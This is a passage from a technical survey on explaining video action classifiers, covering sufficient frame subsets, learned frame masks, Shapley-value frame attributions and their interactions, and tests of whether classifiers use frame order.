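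Carter and colleagues prove that the search meets all three criteria in some simple cases. One is a classifier whose confidence rises with a weighted sum of the input's features. Another is a classifier that needs only one of several separate groups of features; the search then returns each group. If the classifier needs all the groups, the search returns them combined as one subset. Real video classifiers may not behave in any of these ways.

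### Subset size and tolerance

Wijayasingha ran the search at six tolerances on four combinations of classifier and dataset. Each cell shows the classifier's accuracy when given only a sufficient subset, followed by the average number of frames per subset.

| Tolerance | mc3-18, UCF101 | r3d-18, UCF101 | V-JEPA 2, Something-Something v2 | TimeSformer, Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
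| 0 | 0.84 / 1.2 | 0.81 / 4.8 | 0.67 / 4.8 | 0.48 / 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 / 1.1 | 0.81 / 3.4 | 0.68 / 3.4 | 0.48 / 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 / 1.1 | 0.81 / 3.1 | 0.68 / 3.1 | 0.48 / 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 / 1.0 | 0.81 / 2.9 | 0.68 / 2.9 | 0.47 / 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 / 1.0 | 0.80 / 2.7 | 0.68 / 2.7 | 0.47 / 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 / 1.0 | 0.80 / 2.5 | 0.67 / 2.5 | 0.46 / 2.3 |
| Whole clip | 0.85 / 16 | 0.81 / 16 | 0.67 / 16 | 0.48 / 8 |

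The frame counts for r3d-18 and V-JEPA 2 are identical at every tolerance, although the networks and datasets differ. This is probably a copying error, and the r3d-18 counts are more likely to be wrong. Wijayasingha found that most UCF101 subsets contain a single frame, which fits the mc3-18 counts but is hard to reconcile with the r3d-18 average of 3.4. The V-JEPA 2 counts are similar to those of TimeSformer on the same dataset. The r3d-18 counts are best ignored until someone corrects the table.

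A small tolerance achieves most of the reduction in subset size. For V-JEPA 2, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 removes 1.4 frames, and raising it further to 0.5 removes only 0.9 more. This supports Wijayasingha's choice of 0.1, though he calls any choice subjective and suggests that one could adapt the tolerance to each clip.

The search almost ensures that accuracy stays steady at low tolerances. If a classifier's confidence in its prediction is above 0.56, a drop of 10% leaves it above 0.5, so no other class can overtake it. At a tolerance of 0.5 the search gives no such assurance, so the results are more informative. V-JEPA 2 kept its full accuracy with an average of 2.5 frames, while TimeSformer lost two percentage points with 2.3.

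At a tolerance of 0, a subset must equal or exceed the confidence of the whole clip. The whole clip always qualifies, but the subsets found for V-JEPA 2 averaged only 4.8 frames. Some of these subsets may tie with the whole clip because both confidences are very close to 1. In the other cases, removing frames must have raised the confidence, so the conditions under which the search can miss subsets are common in practice. Carter and colleagues (2020) found the same effect with pixels. Three image networks were on average 0.012 to 0.035 more confident when given only the 5% of pixels that backward selection had kept than when given the whole image. Part of any such rise comes from the search itself, which picks the highest of many confidences at every step.

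V-JEPA 2 averaged 3.6 separate subsets per clip and had an accuracy of 0.67, while TimeSformer averaged 1.9 and had an accuracy of 0.48. Wijayasingha suggests that relying on more subsets may make a classifier more robust, in line with earlier work on other models. But V-JEPA 2 takes twice as many frames as TimeSformer, which leaves more room for subsets that do not overlap. The two classifiers have almost the same number of subsets per input frame, 0.23 and 0.24. Wijayasingha also acknowledges that several subsets may show the same evidence. In the cello clip, for example, subsets D and E show the same view of a cello.

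A frame subset explains only the classifier it was found with. On UCF101, accuracy fell substantially when Wijayasingha gave classifiers the frames that a different classifier needed. The size of the drop varied: it was modest when r3d-18 received mc3-18's subsets and considerably larger when mc3-18 received r3d-18's. Carter and colleagues found a more extreme effect in images. One network was 94.8% accurate when it saw only the 5% of pixels selected using that network, but a second network with the same design and training data and a different random initialization was only 25.8% accurate on the same pixels. Comparing two video classifiers therefore requires running the search on each.

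### Faster searches

The number of evaluations in backward selection grows with the square of the number of frames, and a pass over 64 frames takes 2,079. The problem is far worse for large photographs, so Carter and colleagues (2020) replaced the separate trials with a gradient, which estimates the effect of masking each part from one backward calculation through the network. They also removed several parts at a time. Removing 64 frames in groups of four would take 16 gradient calculations. The resulting subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than those from the full search. The gradient also requires a fill-in that can be applied gradually, such as fading a frame to black, which rules out forward fill because it either replaces a frame or leaves it alone.

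In *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha instead exploits the similarity of neighbouring frames. The algorithm first tests whether replacing the first two frames with copies of either one changes the classifier's output by less than a threshold. If so, the better frame becomes the group's keyframe, and the algorithm tries to add the third frame by testing whether copies of the current keyframe or the new frame can replace all three. If neither can, the group is finished and the new frame starts the next one. Each frame after the first requires two evaluations, so 16 frames take 30.

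The pretending clip takes four evaluations. Copies of B can replace A and B, since B, B, C has a confidence of 0.85. Neither B nor C can replace all three frames, so the algorithm returns B and C, the same frames as backward selection. (The original algorithm measures changes in the gap between the top raw score and the next few, not changes in confidence.)

The two methods can give very different answers on other clips. Grouping keeps a frame from every stretch of the clip, including stretches the classifier doesn't need. If a clip showed a cello, then the audience, then the cello again, grouping might return three keyframes where backward selection would return one. Wijayasingha also tests each group with the rest of the clip intact, so that earlier groups do not influence later ones. Replacements that are harmless individually may therefore change the prediction when combined. The threshold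 controls this combined change only indirectly. Lowering it gives more groups and a condensed clip closer to the original, but one can measure how close only at the end. Grouping is therefore better for condensing a clip than for finding the few frames that suffice.

### Learned frame masks

Another way to choose frames is to optimise a mask, which gives each part of the input a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). An optimiser adjusts all the numbers together in small steps to keep the class confidence high. In *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave a number to every pixel of every frame and blurred the pixels with low values. They added a term that gathers the kept pixels into compact regions of space and time, since scattered pixels could fool the network as adversarial examples do. Their method highlights regions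 but does not separately select frames.

Vasu and colleagues optimise two masks together, one for pixels and one for frames, while the classifier stays unchanged. They designed the method mainly for classifiers with separate outputs for the verb and the noun, such as "pour" and "water". Confidence in the noun guides the pixel mask, and confidence in the verb guides the frame mask. A penalty applies when the pixel mask highlights anything in frames that the frame mask has discarded.

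The method replaces each frame that has a low mask value with a copy of the nearest kept frame, whether earlier or later. In the rolling-ball clip, position 4 would receive frame 5, whereas forward fill would put frame 2 there. This hard replacement avoids blending two pictures, but it makes optimisation difficult. A tiny change in a mask value usually leaves the clip unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Vasu and colleagues therefore run the classifier on the hard version but compute the gradient as if the frames had been blended. They prove that the resulting error is small when one replacement clearly outweighs the others or when the possible replacements look alike.

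The masks also need a limit on their size. Li and colleagues sorted the mask values from largest to smallest and compared them with a template that has ones up to the allowed budget and zeros after it. Vasu and colleagues changed this into a one-sided penalty. If mᵢ is the i-th largest of N mask values and tᵢ is the matching value in the template, the two penalties are

two-sided: (1/N) Σ (mᵢ − tᵢ)²

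one-sided: (1/N) Σ max(0, mᵢ − tᵢ)².

For eight frames and a budget of four, a mask that keeps six frames has a penalty of 0.25 under either formula. A mask that keeps two frames also has a two-sided penalty of 0.25, but its one-sided penalty is zero. The two-sided version therefore pushes every explanation towards the same size, even for clips in which one frame is enough. With the one-sided version, masks ended up well below their budgets. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, a collection of first-person kitchen clips, the budget was 50% of the frames, and the masks for TSM kept 24.5%. (TSM is a network that shifts some features between neighbouring frames.)

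A mask below its budget is not necessarily the smallest possible, because the size penalty has no effect once the budget is met. The optimiser starts every frame at a low value, about 0.27, and the final size depends partly on how long it runs. Vasu and colleagues chose 500 steps, and found that the masks preserved more confidence with more steps. The results also depend on the weights of the penalties, which they tuned on separate clips. The search has only one such setting, its tolerance.

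The optimisation took 11.7 seconds per clip for TSM on the kitchen datasets and 18.1 seconds on Something-Something v2. Processing eight clips together reduced the time to about 2 seconds per clip. These classifiers receive eight frames, so trying all 255 selections would take about half as many classifier runs as the 500 optimisation steps and would need no gradients. With so few frames, the optimisation is worth using only because it also finds the pixels.

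In one of their examples, TSM labels a clip "pour water". The frame mask keeps two of the eight frames, both showing a hand working the tap above a pot, and discards those in which the camera shows the whole sink or turns away. The pixel mask covers the tap, the pot and the hand. The division between verb and noun is less clean than the design suggests, because by the end of the optimisation the noun typically influenced the frame mask as much as the verb did. A frame may therefore be in the mask because it shows the object well.

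The method also does not guarantee that the selected frames are enough to keep the prediction. They preserved TSM's prediction in 98% of clips from EPIC-Kitchens-55 and 99% from EGTEA Gaze+, another kitchen dataset, but in only 13% of clips from Something-Something v2. On that dataset, most of the masks select frames that affect TSM's prediction but are not enough to preserve it.

Something-Something v2 causes a further problem. Its classifiers have one output for the whole action, so no separate verb confidence is available to guide the frame mask. Vasu and colleagues substitute optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames, and add a term that draws the mask towards frames with more movement. They tested its effect on 50 clips:

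| | With the flow term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between mask and movement | 0.37 | −0.21 |
| Frames kept | 67% | 38% |
| Predictions preserved | 47% | 18% |

Without the flow term, the mask leaned slightly towards frames with less movement. A mask that selects frames with more movement is therefore weak evidence that a single-output classifier uses motion, because the method favours those frames. The size of the effect is uncertain. The masks kept only 22% of frames in the main test, which used the same flow term on 200 clips, so these 50 clips may not be typical.

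### Choosing a method

For a clip of up to 16 frames, a search is the better way to find which frames suffice. It uses only the classifier's confidences, so it also works on a model available only over the internet. It can return several subsets, all of which pass the threshold by construction. With eight frames or fewer, it is best to check every subset.

A learned mask is worth using when the location within the frame matters as well as the moment, and when the classifier has separate verb and noun outputs. It needs access to the classifier's gradients. The number of steps does not have to grow with the number of frames, so the method could suit longer inputs. However, Vasu and colleagues tested it on only eight frames and consider it unsuitable for longer interactions.

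The methods also work in sequence. One can run the classifier on the frames that a mask keeps, with their pixels intact, and then use backward selection to discard any unnecessary ones. If the kept frames do not meet the threshold, as most did not for TSM on Something-Something v2, the search has to start again from the whole clip.

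## Dividing the class score among the frames

Backward selection finds that frames B and C are enough for the pretending clip, but it does not measure how much each one adds. A frame attribution measures this by combining the effects a frame has when added to different sets of frames. Adding B raises the class score by 0.05 if the clip is empty and by 0.65 if it already contains C. Price and Damen call each such change in score a marginal contribution. They average a frame's marginal contributions using a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a reward among players who earned it together.

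### The Shapley value

The rule imagines building up the clip one frame at a time and crediting each frame with the change in confidence when it joins. Since the credit depends on which frames joined earlier, the rule averages over every order of joining. The classifier still sees the frames in their original sequence. The pretending clip has six orders of joining:

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
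|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| A, C, B | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| B, C, A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| C, A, B | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| C, B, A | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.058 | 0.358 | 0.433 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.85, the difference between the confidence on the whole clip (0.90) and on an empty one (0.05).

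Many orders repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula sums over subsets instead. For frame i in a clip of n frames,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every subset that lacks frame i, |S| is the number of frames in S, and f is the class score. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the frames in S join before i. With three frames, it is 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each single frame and 1/3 for the pair. For B, that gives 0.05/3 + 0.10/6 + 0.65/6 + 0.65/3 = 0.358.

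Price and Damen justify the rule with three requirements, or axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The attributions add up to the score on the clip minus the score on an empty clip.
- **Symmetry.** Two frames get equal attributions if swapping one for the other never changes the score of any subset.
- **Monotonicity.** If adding a frame always helps one class at least as much as another, the frame's attribution for the first class is at least as high.

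Only the Shapley value satisfies all three axioms. The axioms determine how to divide a score, but not which score to divide or what happens to a removed frame. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different choices give such different results that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning. In the pretending clip, for example, A receives 7% of the total credit when the score is a probability and 11% when it is in log-odds.

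### From 10¹⁴ evaluations to 49,000

An exact calculation and an exhaustive search for sufficient subsets both need the score of every subset, so one run can provide the scores for both. With Price and Damen's frame-relation network (TRN), this took only 6.8 seconds per 16-frame clip on one graphics card, because the frame features were stored and only the small networks that compare frames had to run again. An exact calculation for a 49-frame clip would take about 10¹⁴ evaluations.

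Their sampling method relies on another way of writing the Shapley value. Choosing a subset size uniformly at random, and then a random subset of that size, gives each subset its exact weight in the formula. They can therefore estimate a frame's average contribution at each size and then average over the sizes.

The algorithm begins with the single frames. It extends each subset by one frame in every possible way, keeps a random sample of the results up to a fixed limit, and repeats until it reaches the whole clip. Each sampled subset contains smaller subsets that the algorithm has already scored, so the algorithm reuses those scores to compute the multi-scale model's output. For each frame, at every subset size, it compares the average score of the subsets that contain the frame with the average score of the subsets one frame shorter that lack it. This procedure reduces the 49-frame calculation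 to 49,000 evaluations.

Price and Damen checked the estimates on 1,000 clips of 16 frames. With up to 256 subsets per size and four rounds of sampling, the algorithm covered less than 19% of the subsets, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact values. They could not compute exact values for 49 frames, so they showed only that the estimates there followed a curve similar to that of the exact values for 16 evenly spaced frames.

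Sampling does not always work this well. In *Sufficient Frame Subsets*, Wijayasingha ranked frames by sampled Shapley values, added them to the clip in that order, and averaged the class confidence along the way. For V-JEPA 2 the average was 0.573, against 0.572 for a random order, and the other three classifiers showed equally small differences. Backward selection reached 0.783 for V-JEPA 2. Part of this gap is expected, because Shapley values measure each frame's average contribution rather than how well the top-ranked frames work together. But exact values should still beat a random order, so sampling noise is a likely cause of the poor result. Computing exact values is safer for 8 or 16 frames.

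### Frames that lower the score

Price and Damen applied the method to two older networks, TRN and the Temporal Segment Network (TSN), on the validation set of Something-Something v2. They call a frame supporting if its attribution is positive and distracting otherwise. With TRN and eight frames per clip, on average four frames lowered the score of the true class. They could remove six of the eight frames, starting with the lowest attribution, without losing accuracy.

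Discarding four frames raised TRN's accuracy by 20%. The increase was 8% when the frames were ranked with Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal features by the gradient of the class score. It was 7% with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

These gains don't offer a way to improve a classifier, because the attributions were for the true class, which requires the true label. If a classifier mistakes one action for another, removing the frames that count against the right answer will often correct it. Without the label, one could only compute attributions for the predicted class, and removing the frames that count against that class would tend to reinforce the mistake. The comparison with the gradient methods is more informative, although it favours Shapley values, which are computed by the same kind of frame removal that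 the test uses.

The three methods agreed much more closely on TSN than on TRN. The correlation between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients was 0.85 for TSN and 0.60 for TRN; with Grad-CAM it was 0.89 and 0.56. A plausible reason is that TSN averages separate frame scores, so a frame's effect depends less on the other frames. In one clip of somebody closing a cupboard, TRN's Shapley values highlighted both the first frame, where the cupboard was open, and the frame where the door had just closed. The gradient methods highlighted only the first frame.

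"Distracting" is also too strong a word for every frame with a negative Shapley value, because a frame can get one by showing the right action less clearly than the rest. Suppose a network averages the confidences of eight frames, seven with 0.90 and one with 0.50, and gives an empty clip 0.05. The weaker frame alone scores ten times as high as the empty clip, yet its Shapley value is about −0.03, because adding it usually lowers an average that the other frames have already raised. The multi-scale version of TRN also averages over groups of frames, so some of its distracting frames may have negative values for the same reason. This would also fit Price and Damen's finding that the proportion of supporting frames falls as the network receives more frames.

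### Comparing the true class with the predicted one

To investigate a mistake, Price and Damen subtract a frame's attribution for the wrongly predicted class from its attribution for the true class, and call the result a class-contrastive value. Shapley values are linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum or difference of scores are the sum or difference of the attributions. The class-contrastive value is therefore the frame's Shapley value for the true-class score minus the predicted-class score.

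Here is an invented misclassified clip, in which both classes have a confidence of 0.05 when the clip is empty:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Whole-clip confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Predicted class | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Class-contrastive value | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Frame 2 slightly supports the true class but supports the wrong class much more, as its contrastive value shows. An attribution for the true class alone would not reveal how the frame contributes to the error.

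Price and Damen give a real example in which somebody plugs a cable into a laptop and then pulls it out. The frames showing the cable being plugged in supported both the true class and the predicted class. The frame showing the cable unplugged would have distinguished the two classes, but it supported the true class too weakly.

When the class scores are probabilities, they add up to one for every subset of frames. If the scores for an empty clip also add up to one, each frame's attributions add up to zero across the classes. A frame with a negative attribution for the true class must then have raised the score of at least one other class, and it is worth finding out which. Price and Damen warn that attributions become uninformative when the class score is very small, as it may be for the true class of a badly misclassified clip.

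### What single-frame scores hide

The Shapley values of B and C, 0.358 and 0.433, look as if each frame supplied a large piece of evidence. In fact neither does much alone. Their interaction is the confidence on the pair, minus the confidence on each frame, plus the confidence on the empty clip:

0.85 − 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.60.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains how to interpret the sign of an interaction. A positive interaction means that the presence of one frame increases what the other adds to the class score, and a negative one means that it reduces the other's contribution. If B and C contributed independently, their interaction would be zero.

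They also describe the Möbius transform, which splits a score into the separate effect of every frame, pair and larger group. The Shapley value divides each of these effects equally among the frames involved. Applied to the pretending clip, this shows where the attributions come from:

| Source of the effect | Size | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
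| B alone | 0.05 | | 0.05 | |
| C alone | 0.15 | | | 0.15 |
| A with B | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | |
| A with C | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| B with C | 0.60 | | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All three together | −0.05 | −0.017 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.058 | 0.358 | 0.433 |

Of B's Shapley value of 0.358, 0.30 comes from its combination with C. The Shapley values alone don't show that this classifier needs both frames. Another classifier that adds up independent clues from B and C, with no interaction between them, could give 0.41 on B alone, 0.48 on C alone and 0.84 on the two together, and have exactly the same Shapley values.

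The interaction between two frames can also depend on which other frames are present. With A present, the interaction of B and C is 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.55. The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction over all subsets of the other frames, giving 0.575 for B and C. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) treats a positive index as synergy between two inputs and a negative one as redundancy.

Other indices exist because the natural axioms no longer determine a unique answer once pairs can receive credit, as Tsai and colleagues explain. The Shapley interaction index, for instance, does not satisfy efficiency. The three single-frame values already add up to the total of 0.85, so adding the interactions to them would not recover it. It is clearer to report the index separately from the attributions.

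Measuring the interaction of every pair in an otherwise empty 16-frame clip takes only 16 evaluations for single frames and 120 for pairs, plus a value for the empty clip. But the results depend on how the missing frames are filled in. Under forward fill, B alone gives a frozen clip, while B and C together give a clip with a change in it. If the classifier handles frozen clips badly, almost any two different frames could appear to interact. To check for this, one can remove B alone, C alone and both from the full clip, and see whether a similar interaction appears, as it does for the pretending clip with A present.

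### Splitting credit between near-identical frames

The cello clip has the opposite interaction. If the confidence is 0.05 on an empty clip and 0.90 on D alone, on E alone and on both together, the interaction of D and E is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.05 = −0.85. The first frame added receives 0.85 and the second receives 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.425.

This division is fair, but it makes a frame's attribution depend on how many similar frames the clip contains. With 16 interchangeable views of the cello, each would receive 0.053, slightly less than A receives in the pretending clip. Yet any one of the cello frames is enough for the prediction, while A is almost irrelevant to the prediction for the pretending clip.

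Larger models show a similar dilution. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, computed Shapley values for the frames and words that video-language models use to answer multiple-choice questions. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, the frames together accounted for 11% of the total size of the attributions in VideoLLaMA2, which received 16 frames, and 12% in LongVA, which received 128. But in a comparison of the average frame with the average question word and answer word, the frame's share was 30% in VideoLLaMA2 and only 7% in LongVA. The models differ in other ways, so the number of frames may not explain the whole difference.

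Pollard and Wray found that frames with extremely similar content sometimes received very different values. The symmetry axiom doesn't rule this out, because it applies to frames that are interchangeable for the model, and two frames that look alike to a person may not be. Sampling error may also have contributed, since they estimated the values from 5,000 subsets of inputs that could include 180 frames as well as the text.

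Duplicates also change the credit that other frames receive, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, showed with a model that has one redundant input. Suppose that the pretending clip includes a second copy of C, called C′, and that having both copies is no better than having one. The Shapley values become:

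| | A | B | C | C′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clip | 0.058 | 0.358 | 0.433 | |
| With a copy of C | 0.054 | 0.454 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

B now ranks first, ahead even of the two copies of C combined (0.342), although the classifier and the evidence have not changed. B gains because it is more likely to be added after a copy of C, when it contributes most. In a real clip, the same thing could happen if the person held still at the end or the sampling step picked two frames from the same moment.

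Treating the copies as a group solves the problem in this example. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes the Owen value, which divides the score among groups and then each group's share among its members. With C and C′ in one group, B's value returns to 0.358 and the group receives 0.433, or 0.217 for each copy.

Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *What Places an Action Boundary?*, use a similar approach to explain networks that find the start and end of an action in a long video. They restore removed material in random orders, one group of neighbouring time steps at a time, and divide the credit among the groups. The groups match the time resolution at which the network makes the prediction. Restoring whole groups keeps a partly restored video from switching repeatedly between real and replaced material, which could itself move the predicted boundary.

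### Dividing credit among keyframes

A group-based method needs a way to decide which frames belong together. In *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha uses the classifier for this. The grouping algorithm from the previous section condenses the clip to keyframes, and only the keyframes receive Shapley values. In the cello clip, one keyframe would represent both D and E and receive the full 0.85. Grouping also reduces the computation, since five keyframes have only 32 subsets.

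However, the condensed clip can produce a different prediction from the original. The merging threshold sets the largest proportion by which the margin between the top raw score and the average of the next three may fall. A negative threshold requires the margin to grow by at least that proportion.

| Dataset | Threshold | Keyframes per clip | Clips with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | −0.1 | 15.0 | 99.6% |
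| UCF101 | −0.01 | 7.0 | 98.7% |
| UCF101 | 0.0001 | 4.5 | 98.3% |
| UCF101 | 0.01 | 3.7 | 98.0% |
| Something-Something v2 | −1 | 15.9 | 99.8% |
| Something-Something v2 | −0.1 | 11.9 | 96.7% |
| Something-Something v2 | 0.0001 | 6.4 | 90.5% |
| Something-Something v2 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 89.4% |

At the coarser thresholds, condensing the clips changes about one prediction in 50 on UCF101 and one in ten on Something-Something v2. Wijayasingha objects to *Play Fair* because it explains a substitute model, but a similar objection applies to *MoCKEFA*, which explains a substitute clip. Users can at least check each clip and lower the threshold until the prediction matches the original, as Wijayasingha suggests, though the main experiments use a fixed threshold. A matching prediction is not always enough, because the attributions also tended to be worse when condensing a clip had raised the classifier's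 confidence.

Wijayasingha evaluated the attributions by removing keyframes one at a time from the condensed clips, filling the gaps and averaging the class confidence over the removals. If the attributions are good, confidence should stay high when the least important keyframes are removed first and fall quickly when the most important ones are removed first. For methods that score individual frames, Wijayasingha used the mean score of each group. "Partition" is a faster approximation of the Shapley value that divides credit between long stretches of the clip and then within them. "Occlusion" scores a part of the input by how much the output drops when that part is covered.

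| Method | UCF101, least important first | UCF101, most important first | Something-Something v2, least important first | Something-Something v2, most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyframe Shapley, exact | 0.731 | 0.638 | – | – |
| Keyframe Shapley, partition | 0.725 | 0.646 | 0.550 | 0.340 |
| Frame Shapley, partition | 0.708 | 0.663 | 0.516 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.471 | 0.439 |
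| Integrated Gradients | 0.690 | 0.688 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.471 | 0.477 |

Keyframe attributions did best on both datasets. With the partition method, the gap between the two removal orders was 0.079 on UCF101, compared with 0.045 for frame attributions. On Something-Something v2, the gaps were 0.210 and 0.136, respectively. Grad-CAM was no better than a random order.

Some of this advantage comes from the design of the test, which removes whole keyframes from condensed clips. Keyframe Shapley values measure the effect of that same removal. Taking the mean also disadvantages frame attributions. If ten similar frames share a credit of 0.50, their mean is 0.05, so they would rank below a single frame with 0.10. Summing the frame attributions in each group would be fairer, although the example with C and C′ shows that even the sum can understate a group's importance.

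Grouping does not remove all redundancy. Views of the cello before and after a shot of the audience remain separate keyframes and split the credit. Wijayasingha also found very similar adjacent frames in different groups, which choosing a better threshold for each clip might fix.

### Choosing a value for the empty clip

Every frame's Shapley value includes a comparison with the score of an empty clip. Forward fill cannot define that score because it has no frame to copy, so the researcher must choose a baseline. This could be the class's share of the training set, as in Price and Damen, or the classifier's confidence in the class on a black clip.

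With everything else fixed, raising the baseline lowers every frame's attribution by the increase divided by the number of frames. The ranking stays the same, but signs can change. If the baseline for the pretending clip were 0.25 instead of 0.05, each value would fall by 0.067, leaving B at 0.292 and C at 0.367. A would go from 0.058 to −0.008, changing from a supporting frame to a distracting one. Grouping increases this effect because the same change in the baseline shifts each of four keyframes four times as much as each of 16 frames.

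Replacing missing frames with black ones automatically defines the empty clip, but it also changes the score of every other incomplete subset, so a different baseline can change the ranking too. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that such choices heavily influence the results and that it can be unclear how to make them. Before counting distracting frames, one should therefore recompute each frame's sign with at least two baselines and leave out any frame whose sign changes.

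## Inferring which temporal relations the model uses

The search and the attributions both pick out frames B and C of the pretending clip, but neither shows how the classifier uses them. It could be combining the two images, using their order, or responding to how long each one lasts. Telling these apart requires changing the clip again and measuring how the class confidence responds.

| Result | What it supports | Next test |
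|---|---|---|
| One frame suffices | Static evidence is enough for this clip | Keep the pictures and change the movement |
| Two frames suffice only together | The classifier combines them | Reverse the pair |
| Reversing the pair lowers confidence | The classifier uses order | See which class gains confidence |
| Reversing the pair changes little | The pair works in either order | Try the whole clip in reverse |
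| Changing how long each frame lasts alters confidence | Timing may matter | Vary the durations in both directions |

### One sufficient frame

Under forward fill, a one-frame subset becomes a frozen clip. If the confidence stays about the same, the classifier did not need anything that happens between frames to make this prediction, but it may still use movement when it is present. For example, a clip of somebody swimming front crawl might get a confidence of 0.90, and a single frozen frame of the swimmer 0.88. The classifier could also have learned to recognise the arm stroke, and the frozen clip would not show this.

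Shuffling the frames of the full clip might show whether the classifier responds to their order. A frozen clip contains no evidence about the stroke, whereas a shuffled one contains misleading evidence. If shuffling lowers the confidence to 0.50, the classifier responds to frame order even though it can classify the clip without it. Frozen and shuffled clips are therefore not interchangeable as tests, although *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses both in training to make part of a network rely more on static cues.

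*TRoVe* (2025) turns the freeze test into a score for static bias in vision-language models. It groups images that share a static feature, keeps those whose sequences the model misclassified, and measures the model's confidence on an unchanging sequence. High confidence suggests a learned static bias. The method first calibrates the confidences, because an overconfident model would otherwise seem biased on almost any unchanging sequence.

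How much a network relies on order also depends on the static evidence available in training. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) trained two video networks to identify basketball players from their free throws, using shuffled frames for both training and testing. Shuffling reduced accuracy only moderately on ordinary video, but much more on silhouettes, which hide the face, jersey and texture. The same network designs can therefore learn from order but need it less when the jersey is visible. Retraining on shuffled clips measures how useful order is for learning a task. Finding out what an existing classifier uses requires altering the clips without retraining the network.

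If no single frame suffices, that doesn't prove the classifier relies on movement either. It may need two still views, or the frozen input may have disturbed it.

### Two frames that work only together

Frames B and C interact strongly. The classifier's confidence is 0.85 with both but low with either alone, which shows that it combines them. A change between frames is not enough to produce this confidence, because A and B also make a clip with a change in it, and the confidence with them is only 0.20.

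Wijayasingha gives two real examples of such pairs. In a clip of "approaching something with your camera", the sufficient subset shows the object at a distance and then closer. In "bending something until it breaks", V-JEPA 2 needs one frame of an intact match and one of a broken match. Wijayasingha says the first pair conveys the approach and the second captures the transition. A viewer can see both, but the classifier could be treating each pair as two unordered pictures.

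A classifier could ignore order in the match clip without making mistakes, because broken matches do not become whole. The camera clip is a better place to look for reliance on order, because Something-Something also has a class for moving the camera away from something, which contains similar views in the opposite order.

### Reversing the pair

Forward fill turns the subset B and C into the clip B, B, C. Reversing this clip gives C, B, B, which changes the order but keeps exactly the same frames. Swapping B and C gives C, C, B, which also doubles the time that C is visible and halves the time for B, so even a network that averages its frames could respond to the change.

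*RESUME* (2026) explains that reversing a clip is a clean test because a representation that treats all frames symmetrically must give the clip and its reversal the same score. Its experiments confirmed this with a probe, a simple model that takes a network's features as input. When the probe averaged the features over time, reversing the clips did not change its scores at all.

If C, B, B has a confidence of 0.15, the classifier must be using order, since no rule that ignores order could give 0.85 in one direction and 0.15 in the other. If the confidence is 0.80, order contributes almost nothing and the combination of pictures accounts for the prediction. In that case the reversed pair would narrowly miss the threshold of 0.81, so it is better to report the size of the change than whether the pair still passes.

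One can also divide the pair's confidence into a part that is the same in both directions and a part that changes sign. The first part is the average of the two confidences and the second is half their difference:

- With 0.85 and 0.15, the parts are 0.50 and 0.35.
- With 0.85 and 0.80, they are 0.825 and 0.025.

*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) reports an "order share" for the gains from training a video retrieval model. The published shares match the gain on original clips minus the gain on reversed clips, divided by twice the gain on original clips. On one test set, training raised a model's score from 54.8 to 65.3 on the original clips and lowered it from 50.1 to 43.2 on the reversed ones, so the order share is (10.5 + 6.9) / (2 × 10.5), or 83%. For another model, tested on clips from Something-Something v2, the share was 29%. Most of that improvement did not depend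 on the direction of the clips, even though the dataset has a reputation for requiring temporal reasoning.

Confidence can fall even if the classifier does not recognise the new direction, so one should also check which class gains. In the pretending clip, the reversed pair shows an object outside the bag and then inside it, so confidence should move to "putting something into something". If it spreads over unrelated classes, the reversal has probably just disrupted the classification.

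*ORDO* (2026) made this comparison with video language models trained to rely more on frame order. It used 457 questions whose correct answer has a time-reversed counterpart, such as "accelerating" and "decelerating". It measured how often the models chose the counterpart after the video was reversed, which a general drop in accuracy would not show. After training, this rate rose from 19.9% to 54.5% in one model and from 25.8% to 47.3% in another.

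Reversal has a further limitation when a subset contains more than two frames. It exchanges the beginning and the end, and a network may compare only those. To see why, let x₁, x₂, …, x_T be the features of successive frames. Adding up the changes between them gives

(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (x_T − x_{T−1}) = x_T − x₁.

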